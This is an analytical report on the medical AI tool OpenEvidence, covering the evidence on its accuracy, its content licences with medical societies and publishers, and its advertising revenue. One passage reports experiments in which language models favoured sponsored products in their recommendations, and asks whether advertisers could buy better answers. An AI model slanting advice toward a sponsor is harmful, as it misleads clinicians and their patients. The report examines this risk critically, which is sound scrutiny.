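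Two mistakes are too few to estimate an error rate, but the first is troubling because of how doctors use the tool. Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a Boston research centre and helped to lead Wu's study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups "like a drug dose" and a general model for tricky cases. About one in seven of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence ask for information about drugs.

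Iamedicale points out that most published tests of medical AI concern diagnosis and exams, while doctors mainly ask about treatment, and concludes that the tools' reliability on treatments and doses is largely unknown. This slightly overstates the gap, because the cases in Wu's study include decisions about medication. But a large, independent study could easily check the tools' doses against official drug labels, and the results would matter more to patients than another exam score.

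OpenEvidence has also had trouble outside the US. In the summer of 2025, Benjamin and colleagues asked it about ten common conditions from six countries, including Kenya, Oman, Taiwan and Uruguay, telling it each time where they worked. The 11 clinicians gave 80 ratings, and put accuracy in the top two categories 88% of the time. They were less satisfied with how comprehensive the answers were (73%).

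The tool hardly adapted its answers to the country. When asked about a child with a fever in Kenya, it didn't list malaria among the possible causes. Most of its references came from the US, and none came from the poorer countries the researchers call the Global South. Clinicians in the US found its advice closer to their guidelines than clinicians elsewhere did.

The study's authors rated the answers themselves, they knew which tool they were judging, and only three of them worked in the US. The tool has also changed a lot since then. But leaving malaria off that list is clearly a mistake, even if the sample was small. OpenEvidence's plan with Anthropic to serve doctors in Africa and Asia won't do much good unless OpenEvidence fixes this kind of mistake.

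### Do the answers change what doctors decide?

In the earliest study of this question, *The Use of an Artificial Intelligence Platform OpenEvidence to Augment Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), Hurt, Stephenson and colleagues asked OpenEvidence about five patients, one each with high blood pressure, high cholesterol, type 2 diabetes, depression and obesity. The physicians reviewing the answers rated them highly for clarity, relevance and evidence, but said they mostly reinforced the existing plan.

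That result was almost inevitable, because the cases were in the past, so the doctors had already chosen the treatment, and the conditions were ones that a primary care doctor treats every day. The cases came from the Mayo Clinic, according to *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*, and OpenEvidence had started out in a Mayo programme for young companies. The systematic review of 11 studies also found that the tool confirmed decisions more often than it changed them.

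A doctor who is fairly sure of a plan may act sooner, or skip an unnecessary referral, once she sees that the guideline supports it. But an answer that makes her more confident in a wrong plan is harmful. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record what she intended to do before she saw the answer.

Syfrah, a website that copies entries from the US trial registry, lists a study at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts that comes close to testing whether OpenEvidence improves doctors' decisions. Twenty doctors in training ask OpenEvidence their real clinical questions and write down their conclusions. They then look up the same questions in an established source, such as UpToDate, and record whether it changed their minds. Experts rate how appropriate the decisions based on OpenEvidence are. The design shows how often a second source changes a decision, and it protects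 patients because nobody acts on the AI's answer alone. But every participant uses OpenEvidence, so the study can't show whether they decide better than they would have without it. The researchers expected to finish in September 2026.

The best evidence that AI can improve decisions comes from the experiment in Wu's study. Physicians wrote better plans with the GPT-5.4 assistant, or with a free choice of tools, than with conventional resources alone. But they used OpenEvidence only if they chose to, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers later found that only some of the freely chosen tools were associated with better plans.

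Physicians using AI still did worse than the leading models alone. On average they had fewer than two exchanges with the assistant, and they often left out good suggestions it made. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added everything the assistant suggested to their own plans, they would have beaten both their own score and the assistant's.

The scoring exaggerates this apparent under-reliance. The grading software counted an action as missing if the physician implied it without writing it down, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who wrote only the important steps lost marks that a model gained by listing everything. The panel rated medical harm but not cost, so a plan with too many tests could score well if none of them would harm the patient. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence's answers, told Spichak it would be "a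 huge waste of resources" to follow all its recommendations for every patient.

Doctors may still rely on the tool too much in other settings. Iamedicale raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong, because so many questions fall outside the doctor's own field. A direct test would mix wrong answers with right ones about invented patients and count how many of the wrong ones doctors catch. Apparently no one has published such a test of OpenEvidence.

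The same goes for loss of skill, which the editorial on the *JAMA* usage study raised as a concern for young doctors. A teaching hospital could give one group of new doctors the tool from the start and another group a year later, then test both without it. So many young doctors already use OpenEvidence on their phones that it might be hard to find a group willing to wait. No one has published a good measurement even of the time the tool saves, which is probably the main reason doctors use it.

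### Do patients do better?

Ghassemi told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence" to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. The systematic review reached a similar conclusion and called for studies that measure patient outcomes in real practice.

Rodman doubts that this is the right test. He regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works, and says nobody expects a reference work necessarily to affect patients' outcomes. He has a point, because hospitals bought textbooks without waiting for a trial. But unlike a textbook, OpenEvidence writes a new answer each time, and when used inside a patient's record it gives advice about that patient. The closer it comes to recommending a treatment for one person, the more reasonable it is to ask for the kind of evidence that a new treatment needs.

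That evidence would be expensive to gather. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors consult the tool in one visit out of ten, one answer in ten changes the plan, and one changed plan in ten affects the patient's health. The tool would then affect the patient's health in one visit in a thousand, for better or worse. A trial would need a very large number of patients to detect an effect that small, but the effect would matter a great deal across millions of visits.

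In December, OpenEvidence began offering a free connection to hospital records, which creates an opportunity for such a trial. A large health system could turn on the connection in its clinics in random order and compare clinics that have it with those still waiting, using measures it already collects, such as blood pressure control, drug reactions and emergency admissions. But many doctors in the waiting clinics would already be using OpenEvidence in a browser, so the trial would measure what the connection adds and would probably understate the effect of the tool as a whole.

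### Does licensed guidance make the answers better?

ACP's agreement is based on the assumption that OpenEvidence gives better answers with ACP's content than without it. That is plausible, but there seems to be no published comparison of the tool with and without a particular society's guidelines. Existing studies compare whole products, which differ in their models, search software and built-in instructions as well as the content they license.

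The systematic review found that OpenEvidence did best in structured situations covered by a guideline, and that its accuracy varied in complicated ones. Guidelines may improve its answers, but questions with a guideline may simply be easier. In Benjamin's study, the tool's advice matched guidelines less well in countries whose own guidelines it didn't use. A licence would fix this if the cause is missing content, but not if the cause is a search that ranks American documents first.

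In Feng's study, OpenEvidence led the general models by more on source quality than on accuracy, even though those models could search the web. Licensed journals may well have contributed. But OpenEvidence had signed with the two big journal publishers by June 2025, months before Vishwanath's team submitted its paper. Its answers still did worse than those of general models in that paper, so good content evidently isn't enough to put OpenEvidence ahead.

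OpenEvidence could settle the matter quickly by running the same version of its software on the same questions three times: with no ACP documents, with only the free ACP material, and with everything the licence covers. Comparing the first two runs would show what ACP's guidance adds, and comparing the last two would show what the licence adds. The licence could add little for a well-known recommendation that many free sources repeat, but it should add more for details in full documents and tables, such as which people a statement excludes.

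The questions should come from real use, and some should cover topics on which ACP has no advice, to check that the extra documents don't displace better ones. Graders who don't know which run produced an answer could then check citation precision and recall. They should also check whether the answer gives ACP's current advice, including which patients it applies to, under what conditions and how strongly ACP recommends it, and whether the answer mentions guidelines that disagree. Graders shouldn't just be asked whether the advice is right, because an internist and a radiologist would mark the mammogram answer differently.

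The test would need only about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the licensed text corrected 12% of answers and introduced errors into 4%. Feng's team used three times as many questions.

Only the company can switch ACP's content off, but outsiders could compare answers from before and after OpenEvidence added it. Because OpenEvidence keeps changing its software, they would also need to compare answers to questions that ACP's guidance doesn't cover. If the share of good answers rose from 70% to 82% on ACP's topics and from 70% to 76% on the others, ACP's content would account for about six of the twelve points. This works only if someone saved a set of answers before OpenEvidence added the content.

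## What do medical societies and publishers gain and risk by licensing their content?

ACP came late to OpenEvidence, which had been signing content agreements since early 2025, first with the best-known medical journals and then with one specialty society after another. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, had worked with the company even earlier on an Elsevier product, ClinicalKey AI. The tool answers doctors' questions from Elsevier's books, journals and drug references, according to *Elsevier Health partners with OpenEvidence to deliver trusted evidence-based clinical content* (2023).

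| Partner | Announced | Content | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Group | Feb 2025 | Five titles, from 1990 on | Multi-year |
| JAMA Network | June 2025 | 13 journals, full text | Multi-year |
| NCCN (cancer centres) | Nov 2025 | Guidelines, related journal content | Licence; links to source |
| Cardiology college | Nov 2025 | Clinical content | Joint work group |
| Emergency physicians' college | Dec 2025 | Clinical policies, teaching material | None |
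| Family physicians' academy | By Jan 2026 | Two journals | None |
| Wiley, with Cochrane reviews | Mar 2026 | Over 400 journals and books | Five years; Wiley takes a stake |
| Head and neck surgery academy | Mar 2026 | Guideline updating | Pilot project |
| Obstetricians' college | May 2026 | Clinical guidance | Insights from questions |
| Ophthalmology academy | By June 2026 | Guidelines, technology assessments | Licence; usage information |
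| Paediatrics academy | July 2026 | Journals, reference books | Citations and links |
| Springer Nature | Aug 2026 | Peer-reviewed content | Subscription; attribution and links |
| ACP | Nov 2026 | "ACP content" | Licence |

The table leaves out some partners, such as ASCO. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* also names the American Diabetes Association and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

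The journal agreements are fairly simple. According to OpenEvidence (2025), NEJM Group supplies everything that five of its titles have published since 1990, including multimedia. That archive covers most treatments that doctors still use, but also plenty of advice that later trials have overturned, so the software has to account for publication dates. The JAMA Network supplies the full text of 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*.

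Cochrane said that its publisher, Wiley, licensed its systematic reviews to OpenEvidence as part of a larger package. Unlike ACP, which publishes *Annals* itself, many societies also have a commercial company publish their journals, and that company may negotiate with AI companies for them.

The societies' agreements vary more. Some societies announced only what the tool would carry, as the emergency physicians did in ACEP (2025). LAFP's *New partnership brings trusted family medicine guidance to the point of care*, a notice from a state chapter, does the same for the family physicians' journals. The American College of Cardiology also set up a work group with OpenEvidence to look for gaps in knowledge and explore new teaching materials, and planned a podcast series and an AI resource centre with the company.

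### More readers, perhaps fewer visitors

Licensing can bring a society's guidance to clinicians who aren't members. The obstetricians' college has more than 62,000 members, while more than 700,000 clinicians used OpenEvidence in June 2026, and many who ask it about pregnancy or menopause aren't obstetricians. When OpenEvidence announced its agreement with the college, it pointed out that over a third of US counties are maternity care deserts and that clinicians outside the big medical centres are often the first to hear women's health questions. A family doctor in one of those counties is unlikely to belong to the college but may well have the app.

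A society that doesn't license its content could also be at a disadvantage to those that do. ACP and the obstetricians both issued menopause guidance in October 2026, when OpenEvidence had an agreement with the obstetricians but had not yet announced one with ACP. If the software had the full text of the obstetricians' advice but only an abstract of ACP's, its answers about hot flushes could have relied more on the obstetricians' advice.

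OpenEvidence was among the most discussed topics at the 2026 annual meeting of ISMPP, a society for people who work on medical publications, according to *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues. Attendees debated how such tools might change the way doctors find and interpret research, including research that drug companies pay for.

The drawback is that a doctor who gets the recommendation in an answer has less reason to open the guideline. The companies present this as an advantage. Research Information's *Wiley content to power OpenEvidence clinical AI platform* reports their view that doctors will be able to handle unusual questions without leaving the point-of-care environment. But visits help publishers sell advertising and subscriptions, and societies use their websites to tell visitors about courses and membership.

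Licensing can bring a guideline more readers but its website fewer visits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 doctors a month used to open a guideline on a society's website. After the licence, 10,000 a month see its recommendation in an AI answer and 5% of them click through, while the old readers stop coming directly. The website now gets 500 visits a month, half as many as before. A society that exists to improve care should probably accept that trade, but it might not be able to if website income pays for its guidelines.

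So far, Wiley's subscriptions seem to have held up. On the *Q3 2026 Wiley (John) & Sons Inc Earnings Call*, two days after the company announced its OpenEvidence agreement, managers said retention of journal customers was above 99%. Three years of AI chatbots had therefore not driven subscribers away, but the figure came too early to reflect OpenEvidence's use of Wiley's journals. Wiley's subscribers are also mostly institutions on multi-year contracts, and they react more slowly than a doctor choosing where to look something up.

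### Attribution, current versions and lost context

Refusing a licence doesn't keep a guideline out of AI tools. The specialty societies' umbrella body listed the ways in which guidelines already get in, in CMSS's *AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Chart* (2025). Language models trawl the internet, and people, including a society's own members, paste copyrighted material into chatbots. CMSS's remedies include banners on web pages, warnings in the files' metadata, anti-piracy firms and cease-and-desist letters. They would be hard to enforce against thousands of doctors who just want a quick summary, and a society that sends legal threats to its own members may not keep them. (The task force asked its working group for risks and safeguards, not benefits, as CMSS's *Analysis of AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Chart* (2025) explains, so the chart isn't a verdict against licensing.)

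A licence at least lets the publisher set conditions. Springer Nature requires clear attribution, links to the original research and transparency about how OpenEvidence uses the content, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) said answers would cite and link to its material.

A licence also gives a society a regular way to deliver new versions, provided its terms cover them. The paediatricians' announcement names particular editions, including the 2024–2027 edition of the *Red Book*, their reference on infectious diseases. When the next edition comes out, the tool will need to switch to it promptly, because an old edition, even correctly cited, could mislead a doctor treating a child under a new vaccine schedule.

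Conditions on the source text don't necessarily control what the model writes from that text. Under the NCCN agreement, which has the strictest wording, all NCCN information on the platform will adhere to the network's "evidence and quality control review". That could mean NCCN checks samples of the AI's answers, or only that the underlying guideline has been through NCCN's usual review. Reviewing only the guideline wouldn't catch an answer that drops a condition, such as "if the woman wants it" in a recommendation that ACP's committee worded carefully.

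Publishers can reduce this risk by supplying text that people have already shortened, which leaves the model less to condense. Wiley's package includes Cochrane Clinical Answers, in which experts condense long systematic reviews into short, practical summaries. ACP already produces one-page visual versions of its guidelines, and a short text version that kept every exclusion would be easy to add. The model could still omit details from the short version, but a doctor could check an answer against it much faster than against a 20-page guideline.

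### Income

Guidelines are expensive to make, and most of those who benefit from them don't pay for them. A licence fee is one way to recover some of the cost from OpenEvidence, a company valued at $12 billion.

Wiley is the only partner in the table to have indicated roughly how much its agreement is worth. Its chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors that it was a five-year licence worth several million dollars. Wiley's AI revenue from all customers grew from $23 million in the 2024 financial year to $40 million in 2025, and was $42 million in the first nine months of 2026. These figures include money from companies that train models on Wiley's content.

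Wiley may earn little per title from its OpenEvidence licence. If the licence were worth $10 million over five years (an invented figure), Wiley would get $2 million a year for more than 400 titles. That is at most $5,000 per title a year, which wouldn't pay for a systematic review. A society with guidelines that every internist needs might negotiate much more per document, or might license them for free to reach more doctors. Wiley's figures don't show what OpenEvidence pays ACP, if it pays anything.

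Wiley also took a small stake in OpenEvidence, so it will profit if the company grows. This creates a potential conflict of interest, because researchers may well submit studies of OpenEvidence's accuracy to Wiley's medical journals. Editors can manage the conflict by staying independent of the business side, as they already do with advertisers, and the journals should disclose the stake to readers.

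According to the announcement by OpenEvidence and the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the academy keeps "sole intellectual and financial responsibility" for creating its guidelines. The company therefore isn't sponsoring them. Sponsorship would be awkward for any guideline body, especially one like ACP that screens its committee for conflicts of interest. A licence fee is a weaker tie, but a society that came to depend on it would still have a reason to avoid upsetting a company funded by advertising.

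### Learning from what clinicians ask

OpenEvidence can offer societies a record they have never had of what clinicians want to know while treating patients. Ely's team had to follow 103 doctors to collect 1,101 questions, whereas OpenEvidence receives hundreds of times that many in a day.

The obstetricians' college will use what it learns from these questions to refine its guidance and courses. Its chief operating officer, Jennifer Walsh, said they show the challenges clinicians face in practice. The ophthalmology academy will get "high-level usage information" on popular topics and possible gaps in its guidelines. Its chief executive, Stephen McLeod, said this would reveal priorities "we couldn't see before".

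But questions that clinicians ask often don't always need a new guideline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool gets 20,000 questions a month about obesity drugs and 300 about a rare kidney disease, and that existing guidelines answer 95% of the obesity questions and 10% of the kidney questions. Judged by total questions, obesity looks 67 times as important, but it has less than four times as many unanswered questions (1,000 versus 270). A society would want to see the unanswered questions, though even those omit what doctors don't know to ask.

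The users aren't a representative sample of the profession either. Ophthalmologists, for example, make little use of the tool, so an academy that wants to know what interests them will hear from relatively few. It might learn more from emergency and family doctors who ask about red eyes and sudden loss of vision, but their questions would show what other doctors need from ophthalmology, which is useful to know but shouldn't be confused with what interests ophthalmologists. Advertising could also distort the counts if a campaign for a new drug prompts doctors to look it up.

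None of this is a reason to refuse the data. ACP's committee could treat the questions as more suggestions for guideline topics. The risk would be greater if OpenEvidence alone chose which patterns to report, because ACP would then depend on the company's summaries to see the gaps in its guidance.

### Apparent endorsement

When a society's chief executive praises a tool in a press release, doctors may take the licence as a seal of approval. McLeod said his academy had chosen OpenEvidence for the rigour of its approach, which he said "sets the bar for all". The blinded comparisons had conflicting results, so the evidence does not support such a strong claim.

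A society can reasonably say that it vouches only for its own guideline, but a doctor who sees ACP's name in an answer's references may assume that ACP endorses the whole answer, including the material from other papers and the model's own wording.

ACP's arrangement with the reference tool DynaMedex avoids the confusion. ACP oversees peer review of the overview and recommendations on the topics its members use most, and its logo marks the reviewed content. OpenEvidence writes each answer on request, so no society could approve it before the doctor reads it. A short notice would help, like the one The ASCO Post put at the end of its report on the NCCN agreement, which said that ASCO had not reviewed the text.

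### Exclusivity and dependence on one company

Under an exclusive licence, the owner promises not to license the same material to anyone else. The promise may apply only to competitors in one kind of product, or only for a limited time. Buyers usually pay more for an exclusive licence because it keeps the material away from rivals. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license the same content to others.

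NEJM and JAMA content isn't exclusive to OpenEvidence. In April 2026, 14 months after NEJM Group signed with OpenEvidence, Abridge (2026) announced multi-year agreements with both publishers. Abridge makes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, and it also lets clinicians ask medical questions. It already had content from UpToDate, a major reference work, so doctors would be able to draw on all three sources in one place. David Sampson, NEJM Group's chief publishing officer, welcomed each partnership. If his group's contract with OpenEvidence contains any exclusivity, it is narrow enough to allow a deal with a fairly direct competitor.

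Wiley also supplies its content to several AI companies, so it doesn't have to guess which one will win. Kissner described this approach as "partnering, not competing". Wiley's Gateway service puts the full text of articles into Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's cloud service and the search engine Perplexity.

Doctors benefit when societies and publishers license the same content to competing AI companies. If several tools have the same journals and guidelines, the companies must compete on how well they search, write and cite, or on price and convenience. Hughes suggests that OpenEvidence's free connection to hospital records could set it apart in a crowded market.

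But a society can become dependent on OpenEvidence even with a non-exclusive licence. If most doctors end up reading guidelines through the tool, a society may not dare to leave, even if it is free to. When the first agreements come up for renewal, each publisher may need OpenEvidence more than OpenEvidence needs that publisher.

The ear, nose and throat surgeons' foundation, AAO-HNSF, has gone further than other societies by working with OpenEvidence on a method that compares each recommendation in a guideline with the latest research. The method flags a recommendation for review when new evidence supports changing it or confirms it, according to OpenEvidence and AAO-HNSF. The foundation is the first society to try this and has applied it to several guidelines. Its chief research officer, Kristine Schulz, said guidance could stay accurate without "waiting years for a scheduled review cycle".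 Slow review is a real problem, since ACP considers most of its own guidelines lapsed after five years.

Liu argues in *AI-Driven Clinical Guideline Creation at OpenEvidence* that the company's guideline work has strengthened its market position because it goes beyond licensing content. A society would find it harder to move a process its committees rely on to another AI company than to send that company the same PDF.

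Societies also take a scientific risk if the same search software chooses both the papers that doctors see and the papers that prompt a guideline review. A trial that the software misses will be missing from both, so the guideline will seem to agree with the literature. The announcement gave no figures for how often the software's flags for guideline review were right or what they overlooked. Expert volunteers still decide what to change, and a society could guard against the problem by having a librarian run a separate search for a sample of recommendations every year.

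Some societies have their own AI tools. ASCO launched a Guideline Assistant in 2025 that answers only from ASCO content, according to CMSS's *AI and Guidelines*. On 1 July 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics launched an AI assistant that uses only the *Red Book* and keeps readers on the academy's own platform, according to Silverchair (2026), the technology company that helped build it. On 15 July the academy also put the *Red Book* into OpenEvidence. Members who want only the academy's advice can use its assistant, and everyone else can find that advice in OpenEvidence alongside other sources.

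### DynaMedex and ACP's own search

ACP went through something similar in August 2015. As ACP Internist's *Delving into DynaMed Plus* (2015) described, the college replaced ACP Smart Medicine, a reference tool it gave members, with EBSCO's DynaMed Plus. Members were to get free access for two years and then a discount.

Members fared better than that. ACP Internist's *ACP and DynaMed® free ACP member access extended to 2023* (2020) announced a further extension, and in 2026 members still get the current version, DynaMedex, free. By August 2020 ACP had reviewed the main sections of more than 300 topics. ACP has relied on an outside company for its members' main reference tool for 11 years without losing access or its influence over the content. EBSCO had competitors throughout, which may have helped.

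EBSCO and OpenEvidence give ACP different kinds of influence. EBSCO's *American College of Physicians (ACP)* credits ACP's clinical leaders with developing and maintaining DynaMed's internal medicine topics. ACP describes a smaller role, overseeing peer review. Either way, its doctors can correct the text before clinicians read it. Dyna AI, the AI search inside DynaMedex, answers only from that edited content, with citations. It can't find papers that DynaMedex's editors have left out. OpenEvidence should therefore do better on unusual questions, while Dyna AI has fewer chances to make mistakes on common ones.

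ACP also runs its own clinical search, which it says covers *Annals*, a companion journal of case reports, several newsletters, and ACP's online courses, policies and performance measures. A doctor who looked up mammograms there would find ACP's position, but would learn what the Task Force and the radiologists advise only as far as ACP had written about it.

The OpenEvidence agreement might make ACP membership less attractive, because doctors can now get ACP's advice without paying dues. The effect is probably small, because OpenEvidence was already free before ACP signed, and DynaMedex also includes a drug interaction checker, detailed drug monographs, offline use and the continuing education credits doctors need.

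## Who pays for a tool that is free to doctors?

Drug and medical device companies pay for OpenEvidence by advertising to the doctors who use it. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* reports that these companies buy short video ads matched to what a doctor is searching for. A question about diabetes treatments, for example, might bring up a summary sponsored by a drug manufacturer or a banner for a webinar, according to Contrary Research. OpenEvidence's advertising policy (2024) also allows "native" ads, which imitate the content around them.

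Drug companies were spending about $20 billion a year on marketing to American health professionals as of 2019, according to Contrary Research. An ad in OpenEvidence can reach a doctor while she is deciding what to prescribe, whereas a sales representative has to hope she remembers the drug after the visit. Sacra's *Ad-Funded Physician Adoption and Enterprise Expansion* estimates that advertisers pay roughly $70 to $150 or more for every thousand times an ad appears.

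Any other income seems to be small. OpenEvidence has offered free continuing education credits since April 2025, and Contrary Research suggests that doctors or sponsors might eventually pay for courses. According to Financial Radars' *An AI Tool Is Catching On Among Doctors*, Nadler says the core service will stay free and funded by ads. That would still allow him to charge for extras.

### Revenue and valuation

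OpenEvidence is a private company, so the revenue figures come from analysts and journalists' sources. Most are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Asplund's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* estimates $50 million for June 2025 and $150 million for that November. PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026) gives a figure of about $300 million by July 2026, citing a source of the news site The Information. The source also said the company was breaking even on cash flow while still paying to train its models.

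| Period | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | $50 million | $3.5 billion |
| November 2025–January 2026 | $150 million | $12 billion |
| July–October 2026 | $300 million | $15 billion |

eWeek gives $100 million as the revenue for all of 2025. That is probably an annualised figure as well, since by Asplund's estimate the company was earning at only half that rate in June.

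The $12 billion valuation dates from January 2026, when Thrive Capital and DST Global led a $250 million round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Healthcare AI startup OpenEvidence raises $250M at $12B valuation* (2026). MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) put the total raised by then at nearly $700 million. In July the company considered raising $200 million more at a $20 billion valuation, but PYMNTS reported that the round was unlikely to go ahead, partly because new shares would dilute existing owners' stakes. OpenEvidence had also held acquisition talks with a large technology company. Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026) put the valuation at $15 billion in October.

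That is 50 times a year's revenue, so investors are counting on the company to earn far more than it does now. It could show more ads, charge more for them or find something else to sell.

Ad prices may already have risen. Clinicians asked about 28 million questions in June 2026, according to the *JAMA* usage study, and revenue was about $25 million a month, or roughly 90 cents a question. At Sacra's prices, an ad earns 7 to 15 cents each time it is shown, so a doctor would have to see between six and thirteen ads per question to bring in 90 cents. That seems like a lot. More likely, the best placements now cost well over $150 per thousand views, or advertisers also pay for things Sacra's estimate doesn't cover, such as sponsored pages.

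The $300 million a year comes to about $430 for each of the 703,265 clinicians who used the tool that June. An individual subscription to UpToDate, a rival product, costs hundreds of dollars a year, according to Contrary Research, so advertisers are paying about as much for each active user as a subscriber might pay for UpToDate.

### Could an advertiser buy a better answer?

The crudest form of influence would be for a drug company to pay OpenEvidence to recommend its product. This would be technically easy, since OpenEvidence could instruct the model to favour a sponsor or move the sponsor's trials up the list of retrieved papers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve general-purpose language models. A short counter-instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except for harmful sponsored products,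 which still worried the researchers. The experiments weren't about medicine or OpenEvidence, and a doctor who doesn't suspect a sponsor has no reason to type a counter-instruction.

OpenEvidence says it doesn't sell this kind of influence. In its policy, it promises an "impenetrable separation" between answers and ads, describes the two systems as "fully unconnected", and says that ads are clearly marked.

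"Fully unconnected" is hard to reconcile with ads that depend on what the doctor is searching for, because the ad system needs at least the topic of the question. The most important part of the promise can still hold if information passes from the question to the ads but never from the ads to the answer. The policy would be more convincing if it described that arrangement. The policy also lets the company change the rules at any time by posting a new version, so a future owner could legally drop the promise.

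Apparently no outsider has tested the separation between advertising and answers. Doctors are unlikely to notice a small bias on their own. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, most of the doctors NBC News interviewed open the cited sources only when an answer surprises them, and an advertiser's drug wouldn't surprise them if it were a reasonable choice. Researchers could ask the same questions during and after an advertising campaign and count how often the answers put the advertised drug first. They would need to compare the results with those for several drugs without campaigns, because changes in the software and the literature could also affect the answers.

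There is no public evidence that OpenEvidence has broken its promise, and it would risk losing users if it did. Doctors can switch to another free tool in a minute, and proof that OpenEvidence had let someone pay to influence its answers would give them a good reason to.

### How much does an ad beside the answer matter?

Nina Singh and Michelle Mello argued in *JAMA* that an ad can affect a prescription even when the answer next to it is honest. According to a summary posted by Silva in *AI Powered CDS in Medicine*, they wrote that targeted ads can influence clinicians, especially when clinicians see many of them and the ads appear next to relevant questions.

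Research suggests that drug marketing has a real but modest effect on prescribing. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Ian Larkin and colleagues, 2017) examined 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted visits from drug company representatives. Before the restrictions, the promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% among the hospitals' doctors. That share fell by 1.67 percentage points compared with doctors elsewhere, or about one promoted prescription in twelve. A visit from a salesperson is presumably more persuasive than a few seconds of video, but it doesn't take place while the doctor is choosing a drug, so video ads could have a larger or smaller effect than visits.

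Advertisers may be willing to pay even if their ads have little effect on each doctor. Suppose an ad costs 10 cents per showing and one extra patient on the drug is worth $1,000 to the manufacturer (an invented figure). The manufacturer breaks even if one showing in 10,000 leads to an extra patient. Nearly every doctor could then truthfully say that the ads had never changed a prescription. Yet at that rate, with one such ad on each of 28 million questions a month, about 2,800 patients a month would get a different drug because of the ads.

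Some of those patients might be better off, because an ad can remind a doctor of an effective new treatment she had forgotten. But companies choose what to advertise based on what it earns them, and they have little reason to promote an old generic drug that works just as well.

Ads should influence doctors most where the evidence leaves a choice open. For example, ACP ranks semaglutide and tirzepatide equally for obesity. If OpenEvidence reported this accurately next to a video ad for one of the two drugs, the doctor might still lean towards the advertised one. An ad would be much less likely to sway a doctor when there is a strong recommendation for a different drug.

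### What the company chooses to build

Advertising can also shape a product even when no advertiser asks for a change. In *Are physicians easy prey?*, EBSCO complains about drug ads that pop up while a doctor waits for an AI tool's answer. A company that sells ads shown during the wait has less reason to shorten it. It also earns more from questions about conditions with expensive new drugs, which could affect which specialties get new features first.

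A publication that relies on advertising may also fear losing an advertiser, as ACP knows from its own journal. In 1992 *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study by Michael Wilkes and colleagues in which expert reviewers found many drug ads in medical journals misleading. Drug companies responded by withdrawing an estimated $1 million or more in advertising from *Annals*. The editors had published the study despite the risk, but editors who later considered such a paper knew they could lose advertising too.

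OpenEvidence has made at least one choice that could annoy its advertisers. EvidenceGrade can give a C or a D to an answer about a heavily promoted drug, and a company that cared only about keeping advertisers happy would probably not have built it. It would be harder for OpenEvidence to add a feature that shows each drug's price beside that of the cheapest equally good alternative, because many advertisers would hate it, though doctors and patients would find it useful.

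### Medical journals and subscription tools

Medical journals, including *Annals*, have carried drug ads for generations, but the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that best practice prohibits selling ads to run beside editorial content about the same product. EBSCO, which quotes this rule, says that some AI tools now sell ads this way.

EBSCO sells DynaMed by subscription, so it benefits if doctors avoid tools with ads, but its point is still a good one. An editor of a printed journal can move a diabetes ad away from a diabetes article, whereas advertisers on OpenEvidence are paying for their ads to match the doctor's question. The editors' rule covers journals, not software, but the reason for it applies at least as well when a doctor is seeing a patient.

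UpToDate doesn't sell advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*. Hospitals and individual doctors pay for it instead. This removes drug companies' influence, but it also shuts out clinicians whose employers won't pay. A nurse practitioner in a small rural clinic may have to choose between a free tool with ads and a general search engine that also has ads.

Singh and Mello say subscriptions could reduce some of the risks of advertising, but advertising gives access to clinicians outside subscribing institutions. They accept that trade-off and would allow ads if companies labelled them, kept them clearly separate from answers, and strictly limited targeting based on doctors' questions. According to ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches*, another *JAMA* article calls for safeguards to keep AI decision support entirely free of advertising. ACCME accredits continuing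 education for American doctors, and companies may not use that education for marketing. Doctors can earn education credits on OpenEvidence by reviewing questions they asked earlier, when they may have seen drug ads.

A limit on targeting seems the better compromise. OpenEvidence could show a diabetes ad to any internist, except in reply to a question about diabetes. Advertisers would pay less for this, and the difference in price would show how much they value the timing.

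### ACP's rules on industry money

ACP keeps drug company money away from its guidelines. It has long paid for them from its own operating budget, and it screens its guideline committee for conflicts of interest. The 2019 edition of ACP's *Ethics Manual* also strongly discourages doctors from accepting gifts, hospitality and subsidies from industry that might weaken, or appear to weaken, their objectivity.

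A free OpenEvidence account isn't obviously a gift in this sense, because no single company gives it and the doctor doesn't have to listen to a salesperson or feel grateful to one. But drug and device makers pay roughly $430 a year per user for something the doctor would otherwise have to buy, and they do it to influence prescribing, so the manual's concern with appearances seems to apply.

ACP's recommendation on obesity drugs may now appear on the same screen as an obesity drug ad, which is awkward for an organisation whose committee wouldn't let a member with drug company income vote on those drugs. The ad can't change the recommendation, but it can undo some of the committee's effort to keep out drug company influence, because the doctor sees the independent advice and the sales pitch together.

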